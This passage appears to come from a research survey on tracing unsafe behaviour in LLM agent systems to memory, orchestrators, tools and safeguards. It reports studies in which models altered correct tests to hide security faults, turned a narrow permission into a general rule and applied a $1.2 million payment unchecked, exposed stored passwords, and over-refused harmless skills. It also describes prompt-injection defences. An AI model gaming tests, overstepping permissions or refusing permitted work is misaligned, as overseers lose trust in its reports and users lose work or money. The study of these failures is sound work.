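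*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies Shapley values to risk. It divides the total risk in a simulated system among the agents' individual actions, measured against a safe baseline. This can identify the actions that contributed most to a disaster, but an owner deciding whether to replace the memory or the planner needs values for components.

### Minimal repair sets

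A list of minimal repair sets can be more useful for fixing a particular failure than a score for each component. A minimal repair set is a set of changes that turns the failure into a success, where no smaller subset of those changes would do so. Redundant causes have to be repaired together, so the leaking assistant has only one such set, which changes both the memory and the search tool. When causes are jointly necessary, repairing any one of them is enough, so the assistant that deletes files has two sets, one that changes only the planner and one that changes only the file tool.

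Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, search for these sets among the messages of a failed run. Their method starts from a dependency graph, a map of which messages could have influenced which others, and works as follows:

1. It discards messages that could not have influenced the failure.
2. It replaces each remaining message with a correct version, replays the rest of the run, and keeps every replacement that leads to success.
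3. It tests pairs of messages from different agents, provided that neither message influenced the other and their effects meet later in the run. It skips pairs in which one replacement already worked alone.

One test used 90 simulated workflows with planted faults, in which four simple agents passed numbers to one another. The method found every minimal repair set of one or two messages, with an average of 25.3 replays instead of the 56.3 needed to try all single messages and pairs. It also found every such set in 24 further cases with a small language model. Replacing one message at a time missed every repair that required two replacements.

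Choosing the two messages with the highest Shapley values gave the complete answer in only a third of the simulated workflows, those where both messages needed repair. In the others, it still named two messages, although one repair would have been enough. This failure comes partly from the rule of always choosing two, but the more basic problem is that opposite faults had similar Shapley values, as the table above shows.

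The method depends heavily on the graph. When Li and colleagues hid 10 per cent of its links at random, the share of workflows with a completely correct answer fell from 100 to 55.2 per cent. A missing link can make the method discard a message responsible for the failure or overlook a pair. Real logs may well have such gaps, for example when the assistant's planner reads a file that another component wrote and nobody recorded the exchange.

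Even with a complete graph, the method doesn't search for joint repairs to two faulty messages when one influenced the other, and it returned no answer in 30 such cases. The experiments were also easier than a real investigation because the researchers had planted the faults and could supply the correct messages. The assistant's owner would have to write the replacement messages and confirm that they were right.

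### The cost of testing combinations

With *k* components, a full factorial has 2^*k* conditions, so each additional component doubles the number. Testing only single removals and pairs takes far fewer conditions and would expose both of the faults described above, but it would miss cases where three components can all replace one another. The counts in the table include the intact system.

| Components | Single removals only | Single removals and pairs | All combinations |
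|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 16 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 211 | 1,048,576 |

Another way to save runs is to test a chosen half of the combinations. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, did this with four aids for a coding agent: a document search, a memory, a validator and a final check. They ran the eight combinations that contain an even number of aids, which keeps the average effect of each aid separate from the interactions between pairs. The document search had the largest effect, lowering the quality score by 0.037.

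But half a factorial mixes the interactions up with one another. In all eight combinations, the search and the memory match (both present or both absent) exactly when the validator and the final check match, so an interaction in one pair looks identical to an interaction in the other. The design is good for ranking components by their average effects, but an investigator who suspects a particular pair still needs all four conditions for that pair.

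Interactions also take more runs to measure. With *n* runs in each of a pair's four conditions and a single-run variance of *σ*², the estimate of a component's main effect, which is its effect averaged over the presence and absence of the other component, has variance *σ*²/*n*. The estimate of the interaction has variance 4*σ*²/*n*, so detecting an interaction takes about four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of the same size. With unsafe rates of 20 to 30 per cent, detecting a main effect of 10 points takes about 580 runs in total, and detecting an interaction of that size takes about 2,300.

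Jarmak considers factorial experiments worthwhile when the budget allows, but says a series of single comparisons is usually enough to find the first claim that the evidence doesn't support. This is reasonable advice for checking whether a component contributes as much as its designers claim. It works less well for redundant sources of harm, because their individual effects are small and their interaction is large. For the leaking assistant, detecting the memory's 2-point effect would take about 9,300 runs in each of two conditions, while detecting the interaction of −33 points would take only about 50 runs in each of four conditions.

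## What removing memory has shown

Removal experiments provide more direct evidence about unsafe behaviour for memory than for any other component. Researchers have run the same model on the same tasks with and without stored history and counted the unsafe outcomes. In the main experiments, nobody had tampered with the memory, so the harm came from ordinary use.

### Why a rising count proves little

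Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, asked whether an agent becomes less safe as its memory fills up. In one example, an assistant at a medical practice stores notes about a diabetic patient's treatment and family history. When another diabetic patient asks about medication months later, the memory returns the first patient's records, and the assistant copies details from them into its reply.

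Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran such an assistant, with and without a memory, on 1,867 emails from one mailbox at the energy company Enron, dating from January 2000 to August 2001, and kept a running total of its violations. The total rose in both cases. A running total can't fall, and the emails became more frequent and more sensitive as the company approached collapse, so the rise can't show that a growing memory makes an agent less safe.

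Their controlled experiment separates the growth of the memory from changes in the incoming mail:

1. They reset the agent and replay the first ℓ messages to build up its memory.
2. They take a snapshot of the memory and make it read-only, so that testing cannot change it.
3. They give the agent a fixed set of 40 harmless test messages, called probes. The same model answers each probe with the memory and again without it.
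4. They repeat the process with 200 more messages in the memory.

A violation counts as memory-induced only if it meets three conditions. A language model judge must find the reply with memory unsafe, it must find the reply without memory safe, and the unsafe content must match something the memory returned. The rate for a memory built from ℓ messages is then:

q(ℓ) = probes with a memory-induced violation / all probes

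Comparing with the no-memory reply excludes violations that the model would commit anyway. But q(ℓ) doesn't count cases in which the memory prevents a violation, so it can never be negative and, unlike the ordinary effect measure, can't reveal a memory that acts as a safeguard. When a person checked 855 pairs of replies, 177 (20.7 per cent) were unsafe with memory and 83 (9.7 per cent) without. The memory's effect on these pairs was +11 percentage points, which makes it a source of violations.

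The judge's labels for the same pairs give an effect of 20 points, because the judge flagged many safe replies. The person confirmed 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had labelled as memory-induced. The judge wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of safe replies without memory and 16.5 per cent of those with it. This casts doubt on Al-Tawaha and colleagues' argument that such errors raise the rate equally at every memory size and so can't create a trend. In one case the judge flagged the assistant for revealing a patient who appeared in the retrieved notes but not in the reply, and a fuller memory offers more chances for that mistake.

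### Memory size, memory design and the choice of probes

The experiment tested eight memory designs. One returned everything, one kept only the latest messages, one searched by similarity of meaning, and the other five combined search with summaries. They ran on the Enron emails and on two invented streams of about 4,000 messages each, for a medical practice and a university registrar.

The rate usually rose as the memory grew. On the invented streams, it reached 30 to 50 per cent for designs that searched widely through old messages, but often stayed between 10 and 20 per cent for the design that kept only the latest ones. Rates on the Enron emails were lower, about 5 to 15 per cent.

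Summaries could also introduce errors. In one case, the memory held emails promising one employee £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. The summary presented these amounts as a range for European staff, and the assistant told a third employee to expect £20,000, which was not in any email.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the messages, first in blocks of 50 and then individually, to test whether their order mattered. The upward trend persisted after both shuffles, although the rate for MemTree, which arranges notes in a tree, fell substantially after the individual shuffle. The accumulated content therefore mattered more than the order in which it arrived.

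The choice of probes is a bigger concern. One set was a random sample of harmless messages, but the other contained messages on which at least one design had already failed in a pilot run. This selection inflates the violation rates, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues warn against reading them as the frequency in real use.

Selecting messages with a pilot could also produce an upward trend. If the pilot used a large memory, it would select messages for which a dangerous note arrives at some point in the stream, and the rate would rise with ℓ because more of those notes had arrived. The random set avoids this problem and showed the same upward trend at lower rates, so it is better evidence that the risk grows.

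### Agents with access to passwords

A separate experiment used OpenClaw and a similar framework, SecLaw, both of which keep memory in text files. The agents received 20 developer tasks in which following a note they had saved earlier could expose passwords. In one task, the note explained how to run a health check on a service. Al-Tawaha and colleagues added up to 20,000 tokens of routine developer conversations to the memory. Each password was a unique string, so a program could detect exposure in replies, files and tool logs without a judge.

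In all seven combinations of model and framework, exposure became more common as the memory grew, and no agent ever flagged the problem. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10 per cent (two of the 20 tasks) on OpenClaw but reached 30 per cent (six tasks) on SecLaw.

The harmful note was present even without added text, so this experiment tests the effect of surrounding text, not of removing the memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that safety instructions lose influence in a long memory, and that routine talk of configurations makes handling passwords seem normal. Testing filler of equal length about an unrelated subject would help separate the two explanations.

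### Notes from harmless chores

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied memories that the agent writes itself. A model first worked on one of 20 low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The model then finished the chore and saved a note for future sessions.

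The model then faced a high-stakes task in a fresh session, with either no memory, a transcript of the chore, or its own note. One task was to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied it unchecked in none of ten runs without memory, and in all ten runs with a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

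Liang and colleagues counted an action as unsafe if the model took it without asking the user or running an available check that would have revealed the problem. Across four groups of tasks, notes raised the unsafe rate from below 1 per cent to between 66 and 81 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, and to between 35 and 58 per cent for Opus 4.7. The table averages the results for everyday and coding tasks in which the model could ask the user.

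| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

The transcript makes it possible to split the note's effect in two:

U(note) − U(no memory) = [U(transcript) − U(no memory)] + [U(note) − U(transcript)]

The first bracket is the effect of a full record of what happened, and the second is the further effect of what the model chose to write down. For Sonnet 4.6, the first is 32.9 points and the second is 46.7, so more than half of the 79.6-point harm came from what the model wrote down. For Opus 4.8, the second bracket is zero.

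Part of the reason is that the notes turned permission for one chore into a general rule. On a five-level scale of how much a permission covers, 93 per cent of 599 notes were broader than the user's instruction. But breadth can't be the whole explanation, because notes in the lower part of the scale still led to unsafe actions 79 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the broadest. A note is also shorter than a transcript and reads more like an instruction, which may add to its effect. Using a note written by the investigator that keeps the original limits would help to test this.

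Another of their experiments shows that such effects depend on a note's content, not just its presence. Notes from users who had asked for kindness made every Claude model more likely to prefer a user's weaker poem to a better one. Notes from users who had been harmed by careless praise made all the models less likely to prefer the user's poem when it was the stronger one.

Writing notes made the most difference in a test with broken safeguards. Models first repaired ten outdated software tests, as they should have. They were then given correct tests that failed because of a fault in the code, such as granting administrator rights to an unknown role. Sonnet 5 altered the tests to hide the fault in 3.2 per cent of runs without memory, 0.8 per cent with transcripts and 82.3 per cent with its own notes. But each model wrote only six series of notes, so one unusual series can shift a rate considerably.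 This may explain why the share of faults Opus 4.8 hid rose from 8 per cent after five repairs to 41 per cent after ten, then fell to 18 per cent after fifteen.

These rates do not estimate how often agents cause such harm in practice, because Liang and colleagues deliberately built tasks to which the remembered permission did not apply. Five of the six models also came from one company. The comparison still isolates the effect of memory unusually well, because the right action on each task was the same with or without a memory.

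### Content and length

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures cooperation, so it bears on safety only indirectly. Copies of a language model played games in which each player can gain by exploiting the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. The study tested seven models in four games of up to 500 rounds and varied the number of past rounds the models could see from 0 to 80. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

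In a game about trust, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 50.8 per cent of rounds when it could see the last two rounds, 6.9 per cent when it could see 80, and 0.2 per cent when it could see none. An investigator who compared only the 80-round history with no history would have concluded that memory slightly helped, and would have missed the much higher cooperation with a two-round history.

The length of the history alone can't explain the decline in cooperation. Liu, Li and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds in which everyone cooperated. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models they tested, and it rose less when they left more of the real rounds in place.

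However, the replacement both removed records of betrayal and added records of trustworthy behaviour, and either change could have restored cooperation. Rounds from an unrelated game would be a more neutral substitute.

### Storage, retrieval or misplaced trust

Switching off a memory shows whether a behaviour depends on it, but not which fault caused the behaviour. Suppose the office assistant leaks a rival's price, and the leak stops when its memory is switched off. The memory may have dropped the word "confidential" when it stored the note, its search may have returned a note about the wrong client, or the model may have received a correctly labelled note and sent the price anyway.

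*MemSecBench* (2026) gives an example of faulty storage, in which the agent saves a temporary instruction without its date and so turns it into a lasting rule. Chen and colleagues point out that storage determines what can persist, and retrieval then determines which part of it becomes evidence for the current task.

The three main studies differ in how far they separate storage, retrieval and use. Liang and colleagues loaded each memory automatically, so retrieval can't have caused the failures. The transcripts were accurate records but still raised the unsafe rate, which suggests a problem in how the models used them. Notes raised the rate more than transcripts did, suggesting a problem in storage as well.

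How the model used its memory also mattered in the trust game. With 80 rounds of history, Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated when it answered immediately, but cooperated in only 6.9 per cent of rounds when it first wrote out its reasoning. The comparison isn't perfect, because each version's moves became part of its history, so the two versions soon had different histories.

In the office experiments, all three stages could have contributed. The memory that kept only the latest messages could have had a low rate because retrieval was narrower or because older messages were lost from storage.

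Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, separate the stages by replacing them with ideal versions. They measure accuracy three times: with the agent's normal memory (A₁), with a perfect search of the agent's own notes (A₂), and with the relevant passages from the original history (A₃). Then:

retrieval error = A₂ − A₁

storage error = A₃ − A₂

use error = 1 − A₃

Someone investigating leaks would have to adapt this, because for safety, the ideal search returns only notes that the assistant is allowed to use for the request. The table continues the office assistant example with two more invented rates.

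| Condition | Leak rate | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Normal memory | 12% | |
| Same notes, but only those permitted for this request | 8% | 4 points, from retrieval |
| Permitted notes, rewritten with their original limits | 5% | 3 points, from storage |
| No memory | 3% | 2 points, from having notes at all |

The result depends on the order of the replacements. A model that always checked the recipient might have prevented all 9 points of leaks, even with the original notes and search. The investigator therefore also needs to test the use of notes separately, by giving another model the same notes the first one received. Zhu and colleagues treat their results as a guide to which stage to repair, not as an exact division of blame.

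Adding a check before the agent acts is another way to change how it uses its memory. In *SafeCommit* (2026), an agent that acted on a single plausible reading of its memory took unsafe actions in 41.2 per cent of episodes. An agent that considered several readings, and looked up facts to decide between them, took unsafe actions in 2.6 per cent and completed 97.4 per cent of its tasks. Without the extra lookups, the unsafe rate stayed at about that lower level, but the agent completed only 44.7 per cent of tasks. Such a check can also catch bad notes and bad searches, so its success doesn't prove that the model caused the failures.

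### Planting a fault and removing single notes

Planting a known fault shows how easily storage errors can be mistaken for errors in how a system uses its memory. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) altered one fact in a stored record and traced its effect on the answer. As a sham control, they reordered the record's sentences without changing any facts. Of the questions the system had previously answered correctly, it got 45 per cent wrong after the alteration and 2 per cent wrong after the reordering. It cited the altered record in 97 per cent of the wrong answers.

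When Jiang and colleagues told the model that such an answer was wrong, it mostly attributed the error to its own answering, because the record appeared to support the answer. A rule in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) could lead to the same misattribution, because it classifies a wrong answer as a failure of use whenever the memory returned at least one relevant entry, even if that entry is wrong.

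The same method would work for leaks. The investigator could remove the confidentiality label from one note, reorder the sentences of an identical note, and compare the leak rates. If removing the label makes no difference, the model was probably ignoring labels, and better storage won't stop the leaks.

Deleting individual notes can narrow the search further, but it has the same weaknesses as removing single components. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, altering a fact raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other record contained the correct information, but by only 10 when one did. Chen and colleagues describe experiences that cause harm only when the agent recalls them together.

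*MemTrace* (2026) also points out that in agents with long-term memory, the fault may date from long before the leak. An investigator who has saved a snapshot of the memory after each session can run the same request several times against each snapshot. If leaks become common between two snapshots, the notes that the assistant added or rewrote in the session between them are the first ones to delete or restore.

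## What changing planners, orchestrators, tools and rules has shown

An orchestrator is harder to test than a memory because it controls what the other parts read. Replacing it can change all their inputs, so an investigator may blame the orchestrator's design for a failure caused by lost text. This happened in the largest experiment on scaffolds and safety.

### The missing answer options

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put the same test questions to six models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4. Each model answered by direct call and through three scaffolds:

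- In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator.
- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second call criticises the first answer, and the model may revise it once.
- In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate workers answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

The questions came from four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated opinions) and whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Gringras scored 60,112 answers as safe or unsafe.

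With a direct call, 75.9 per cent of answers were safe. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, within Gringras's equivalence margin of 2 points. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. Most of that fall came from the truthfulness test, where the share of "safe" answers, meaning correct ones, dropped from 83.5 to 64.2 per cent. On the refusal test, map-reduce raised the share of safe answers by 8.4 points.

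Three of the four tests were mostly or entirely multiple choice, but map-reduce rarely passed the answer options to its workers. Gringras recorded the calls in 150 map-reduce runs and found the options in the input to 75 of the 150 calls that split the question, and in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. Almost all the workers therefore answered open questions, and the final call had to match their answers to options they had never received.

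To test whether this caused the drop, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them. Five models answered the same 200 questions on bias and truthfulness in each condition. The table shows how many answers were safe.

| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
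| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost safe answers, or about 60 per cent. The share ranged from 40 to 91 per cent in four models but was zero in Llama 4, so the missing options can't explain all the losses. The note to consider the options may also have produced some of the recovery by itself.

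Two smaller comparisons suggest that splitting work among several calls does little harm if every worker gets the full question. In one, three workers each received the whole question and a fourth call combined their answers. This gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 on multiple-choice items, the same number as a direct call. In the other, DeepSeek answered 50 bias questions through a map-reduce chain built with the LangChain framework, whose workers also received the original question. DeepSeek's accuracy fell by 4 points, compared with 28 points with Gringras's version.

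### Is the orchestrator unsafe?

Replacing the map-reduce orchestrator with a direct call lowers the rate of unsafe answers by 7.3 points, so the orchestrator is a source of failures by the effect measure. That is true of this configuration, but removing the orchestrator is more drastic than necessary, since passing on the options recovers much of the loss without removing it.

The office assistant could have the same kind of fault. Suppose a user writes "tell the supplier our delivery dates, but don't mention prices", and the orchestrator passes only the first half to the drafting call, which then includes prices. Removing the orchestrator would stop the leak, but so would forwarding the whole request. An investigator can check for this fault before removing anything by comparing the user's request with what each call received.

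An orchestrator's effect on one model may also not hold for another. On the 500 sycophancy questions, map-reduce cut the share of answers in which Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion from 49.0 to 32.2 per cent, but raised Llama 4's share from 11.0 to 29.8 per cent. The average over five models moved by only 0.4 points, which would have hidden both changes.

The sub-questions may explain part of this difference. Some sub-questions repeated the user's political leaning, values or opinions, on 50.4 per cent of questions with Opus and 25.8 per cent with Llama. Opus resisted the user's opinion on 18.7 per cent of the questions where its sub-questions repeated these details, and on 46.0 per cent of the rest. But the two groups contain different questions, and the user's opinion may have been harder to resist in the first group. Deleting the details from the sub-questions and running them again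 would show whether the details reduce resistance.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the model. An earlier version of the analysis detected refusals by searching for keywords, while the final version used a language model as judge. The keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. It gave a rate of 39.3 per cent for information leaking through sub-calls, compared with 4.4 per cent using the judge. One measure of DeepSeek's behaviour fell by 14.2 points under the keyword rule but rose by 3.6 points under the judge. Gringras suggests that the keyword rule misclassified the wordy reasoning of scaffolded agents as partial compliance.

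The main map-reduce result is more reliable, because a program scored three of the four tests by matching the chosen option. The result also held in all 18 versions of the main analysis. But we can infer little from it about leaks or deleted files, because the tests were single questions and the scaffolds had no long-term memory, email or outside data.

### An orchestrator that withholds text on purpose

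Withholding text from part of a system can also protect that part. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent designed to resist hostile instructions hidden in web pages, emails and other tool results. Before calling a tool, the main agent lists the fields it needs, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker reads the raw result and returns only those fields, so most of the hostile text never reaches the main agent.

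Two checks support this isolation. When a worker tries to take a further action with side effects, a validator that has not read the raw result approves or blocks it. If the validator blocks the action, a sanitiser deletes anything that looks like an instruction and the worker tries again.

Wen and colleagues tested the agent with GPT-4o-mini on simulated banking, travel and office tasks. Four of their conditions cover every combination of having or removing the isolation and the pair of checks. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

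| | Without the checks | With the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Without isolation | 30.66% | 8.62% |
| With isolation | 2.19% | 0.78% |

Removing the checks from the full system raises the rate by only 1.4 points, so an owner might drop them to save the cost of running them. But if the isolation failed, the checks would keep the rate at about 9 per cent instead of 31. The interaction is 0.78 − 2.19 − 8.62 + 30.66 = +20.6 points. Redundant safeguards have a positive interaction, unlike redundant sources, because each safeguard has fewer attacks left to stop when the other is present.

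In another of their ablations, removing the validator also changed how often the system sanitised tool results. The validator decides when to sanitise, and the version without it sanitised every result. This lowered the attack rate from 0.78 to 0.18 per cent, but it also deleted useful information, and success on tasks without attacks fell from 64.4 to 50.9 per cent. By the effect measure, the validator would be a source of harm, although the ablation compares selective with constant sanitising. A validator that approved everything would never trigger the sanitiser, so the condition without either check, which had an attack rate of 2.19 per cent, is a better guide to what the validator contributes.

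### Changing the rules, then the agents

In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) changed rules and agents in separate experiments on a simulated mining settlement. The first set used no language model, and the inhabitants were fixed programs. Saboteurs cut supports in the mine at night, the rock face collapsed days later, and a tribunal decided why it had collapsed.

One rule about provenance, the record of where evidence came from, required each warning about a rock face to keep the reading it replaced. This let the tribunal see that a face had deteriorated overnight and examine it for tool marks. Without the rule, the tribunal treated the warning as old information and often blamed an innocent person.

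The researchers compared two versions of the code, identical except for this rule, on 107 verdicts about real sabotage. Without the rule, false accusations rose from 4 to 44 and correct verdicts fell from 75 to 35. Both versions left 28 cases unexplained. The harm was also hard to notice from outside. When Marsden and colleagues gradually corrupted the provenance record, the tribunal still reached as many verdicts, and one indicator of its health improved.

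Another experiment varied the tribunal's access to the inhabitants' beliefs and the legibility of the tool marks. With every mark legible, the tribunal made 4 false accusations in 102 verdicts when it could consult beliefs and none when it could not. With every mark hidden, it made 60 false accusations with access to beliefs; without access it made none, but left all 102 cases unexplained. Access to beliefs appears purely harmful in these results only because nobody witnessed the sabotage. When the researchers gave a miner a truthful eyewitness memory of each attack, where one was available, access to beliefs helped the tribunal name the right culprit in 9 of 11 simulated histories.

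The second set of experiments kept the settlement's rules and changed the inhabitants' minds. The researchers disabled parts of them, stopped and restarted them in the middle of a task, replaced them with the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash, and fed them false information. Five properties held in every run:

- The settlement kept a single official history.
- It refused every invalid action and gave a reason.
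- Restarted inhabitants could recover their duties from the official record.
- It never accepted the same piece of work twice.
- It never accepted a false claim that a duty was complete.

Disabling the filter on what inhabitants stored cut their accepted actions from 16.7 to 5.7 per run. Inhabitants who believed a planted falsehood attempted 5,455 impossible actions because of it, all of which the settlement rejected.

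One objection is that the researchers wrote the settlement's code to have these properties. Marsden and colleagues reply that a database is also designed to stay consistent, and that it is still worth testing whether it does so under load. This is a fair reply for the refusals, which were tested by thousands of invalid attempts. It is weaker for the check on false claims, because the DeepSeek inhabitants made 2,581 claims to have completed a duty and all of them were true. Nobody attempted an invalid action in the 21 runs that compared the intact minds with versions that had parts disabled, so those runs did not test the refusals either.

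The paper reports other limits. It covers only one simulated world. It doesn't cross changes to the rules with changes to the minds, so it can't show whether a weakened rule would still hold against a different kind of mind. Ablating the filter removed three mechanisms at once, any of which could have caused the collapse in activity. The inhabitants, unlike Ash, also had no reason to look for a way around an obstacle.

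### A scripted care service

Medda and Gong (2026), in *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care*, removed six parts, one at a time, from a system that coordinates home care. They used a scripted simulation of 18 situations, with mock tools, no language model, and planner proposals they had written in advance.

| Part removed | Situations handled correctly | Forbidden tool calls | What went wrong |
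|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 | Nothing |
| Record of events | 17 | 0 | A repeated alert triggered the same action twice |
| Care plan and consent | 16 | 2 | Messages could go to a relative without current consent and to the wrong recipient |
| List of open tasks | 12 | 0 | All six unresolved tasks disappeared |
| Record of outcomes | 12 | 0 | No finished task closed, and a resolved request started again |
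| Policy check | 13 | 5 | Actions went ahead without the required approval, consent or data quality |
| Version check | 16 | 0 | Two out-of-date changes went through |

Each removal produced a different pattern of failure. Counting only forbidden tool calls would miss most of these patterns and make four of the six parts appear to contribute nothing. The removals caused 22 failures in only 18 situations, so some situations must depend on more than one part. For example, if the system messages a relative who no longer has consent, either the consent record or the policy check could be missing. Checking whether actions also go ahead without approval would help show which one is missing.

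The neat match between parts and failures is largely a result of the design. Medda and Gong derived the situations from the requirements that the parts were built to meet, and the scripted planner does the same thing every time. They acknowledge that the results show internal consistency, not coverage of real conditions. A language model acting as the planner might never make some of the forbidden proposals, and would probably make others that nobody scripted.

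### Risky skills: model or scaffold?

Agents can install skills written by strangers, and some of these contain harmful steps. For *OpenSkillRisk*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) collected 263 risky skills from public marketplaces and paired each with a harmless request in an isolated test environment. They tested 15 combinations of 13 models and three command-line scaffolds (Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI). The share of tasks with an unsafe action ranged from 17.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to 52.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI.

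Changing the model in a fixed scaffold made a large difference. In Codex, the unsafe rate was 39.2 per cent with GPT-5.1 Codex Mini and 19.4 per cent with GPT-5.4. Only two models ran in more than one scaffold, and for them the scaffold made little difference:

| Model | Unsafe in Codex | Unsafe in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 33.5% | 30.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 18.6% | 20.9% |

With 263 tasks, each difference has a margin of error of 7 or 8 points, so either could be due to chance. GLM's lower rate in Codex may not reflect safer behaviour, because 8.8 per cent of its runs there ended in a technical failure, compared with 1.1 per cent in Claude Code.

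Liu, Hui and colleagues conclude that the scaffold determines whether an agent can stop a risky task. They note that agents in Claude Code often warned the user and gave up, in 38.4 per cent of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while agents in the other two scaffolds almost never did. But the Claude models ran only in Claude Code. GLM 5.1 gave up in 6.1 per cent of its runs there and 1.5 per cent in Codex, so most of the contrast could come from the models. The poor results in Gemini CLI are also hard to attribute, because only Gemini models ran in it. Separating the effects of model and scaffold would require running every model in every scaffold.

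### Rules in the prompt and blocks on tools

The same study tested a "guard skill", a text-only safeguard with advice on recognising risky skills. Leaving it in the skills folder for the agent to open lowered the unsafe rate by 1 to 4 points in four models. Loading it before every task lowered the rate by 11 to 21 points. An investigator who removed the guard from the folder might therefore conclude that its advice was nearly useless, when the agents had probably seldom read it. However, agents that always loaded the guard were overcautious with 22.5 per cent of 40 harmless skills. The researchers wrote the guard using the benchmark's own risk categories, which may have inflated its measured benefit.

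Gringras found a similar loss when varying the instructions in a chain of four calls. A strict instruction to look for bias lowered accuracy on the bias test in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points. Models more often answered that a question could not be decided, even when the passage contained the answer. A strict instruction to look for misconceptions raised truthfulness in all six. Mild instructions in the same four calls changed the bias score by less than 4 points, so the wording mattered more than the number of calls.

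Software that blocks tool calls works without the model's cooperation. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), adding such guardrails lowered the share of unsafe outcomes from 10.6 to 7.1 per cent, while task completion stayed between 34 and 38 per cent. In the 31 cases where an agent revised a blocked plan, it never switched to a different unsafe call. This is encouraging, but with so few cases the true rate of switching could still be nearly 10 per cent. The study also shows that text-only tests are a poor guide to behaviour with tools. GPT-5.3 failed the text test less often than GPT-5.2 (9.4 against 17.0 per cent) but made unsafe tool calls about twice as often (16.8 against 8.0 per cent).

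*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) comes closest to testing the removal of tools. It compares models with and without executable tools in simulated financial transactions, under the same prompts and policies, and finds that access to tools changes how safely they behave. Blocking software could prevent the visible harm while the models kept attempting forbidden transactions. An investigator should therefore count attempts as well as completed harm, because an owner who sees no harm might remove the block and let those transactions through.

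### How the evidence compares

The four kinds of part have received very unequal attention, and scripted simulations supply some of the clearest results.

| Part | Evidence from language models | Evidence from scripted simulations | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Map-reduce and isolated workers | None | Harm in long, ordinary tasks |
| Rules and safeguards | Guard skill, review instructions, checks on tool calls | Provenance rule and dementia care | Agents that search for a way round |
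| Tools | One paired comparison in simulated finance | None | Removal of single tools in other settings |
| Planner | Accuracy only | Proposals fixed in advance | Any count of unsafe outcomes |

The evidence on orchestrators includes the largest experiment and the best-traced cause of failure, a lost instruction, but the measured effect was lower scores on test questions. We don't know whether lost instructions lead to leaks or deletions as often as they lead to wrong answers. The isolation result concerns harmful actions, but it comes from one small, old model under deliberate attack.

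The evidence on safeguards is broader. Studies with language models and studies with scripts both show that removing a check can let harmful actions through, and the factorial experiment on isolation also measures how two safeguards overlap. In most of these studies, the safeguard's own designers tested it against the dangers it was designed for.

Ablating a tool is informative mainly when the agent has another way to cause the harm, or when the tool supplies information rather than carrying out the harm.

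The evidence on planners is the weakest. In the test of all 32 component combinations, planning instructions lowered accuracy on average, but the test did not score safety, and Medda and Gong never removed their planner. An owner who suspects that the office assistant deletes files because its planner writes "clear out old files" has no published rate for comparison. The owner would have to run the assistant with its own plans and with neutral ones, and compare how many files go missing.
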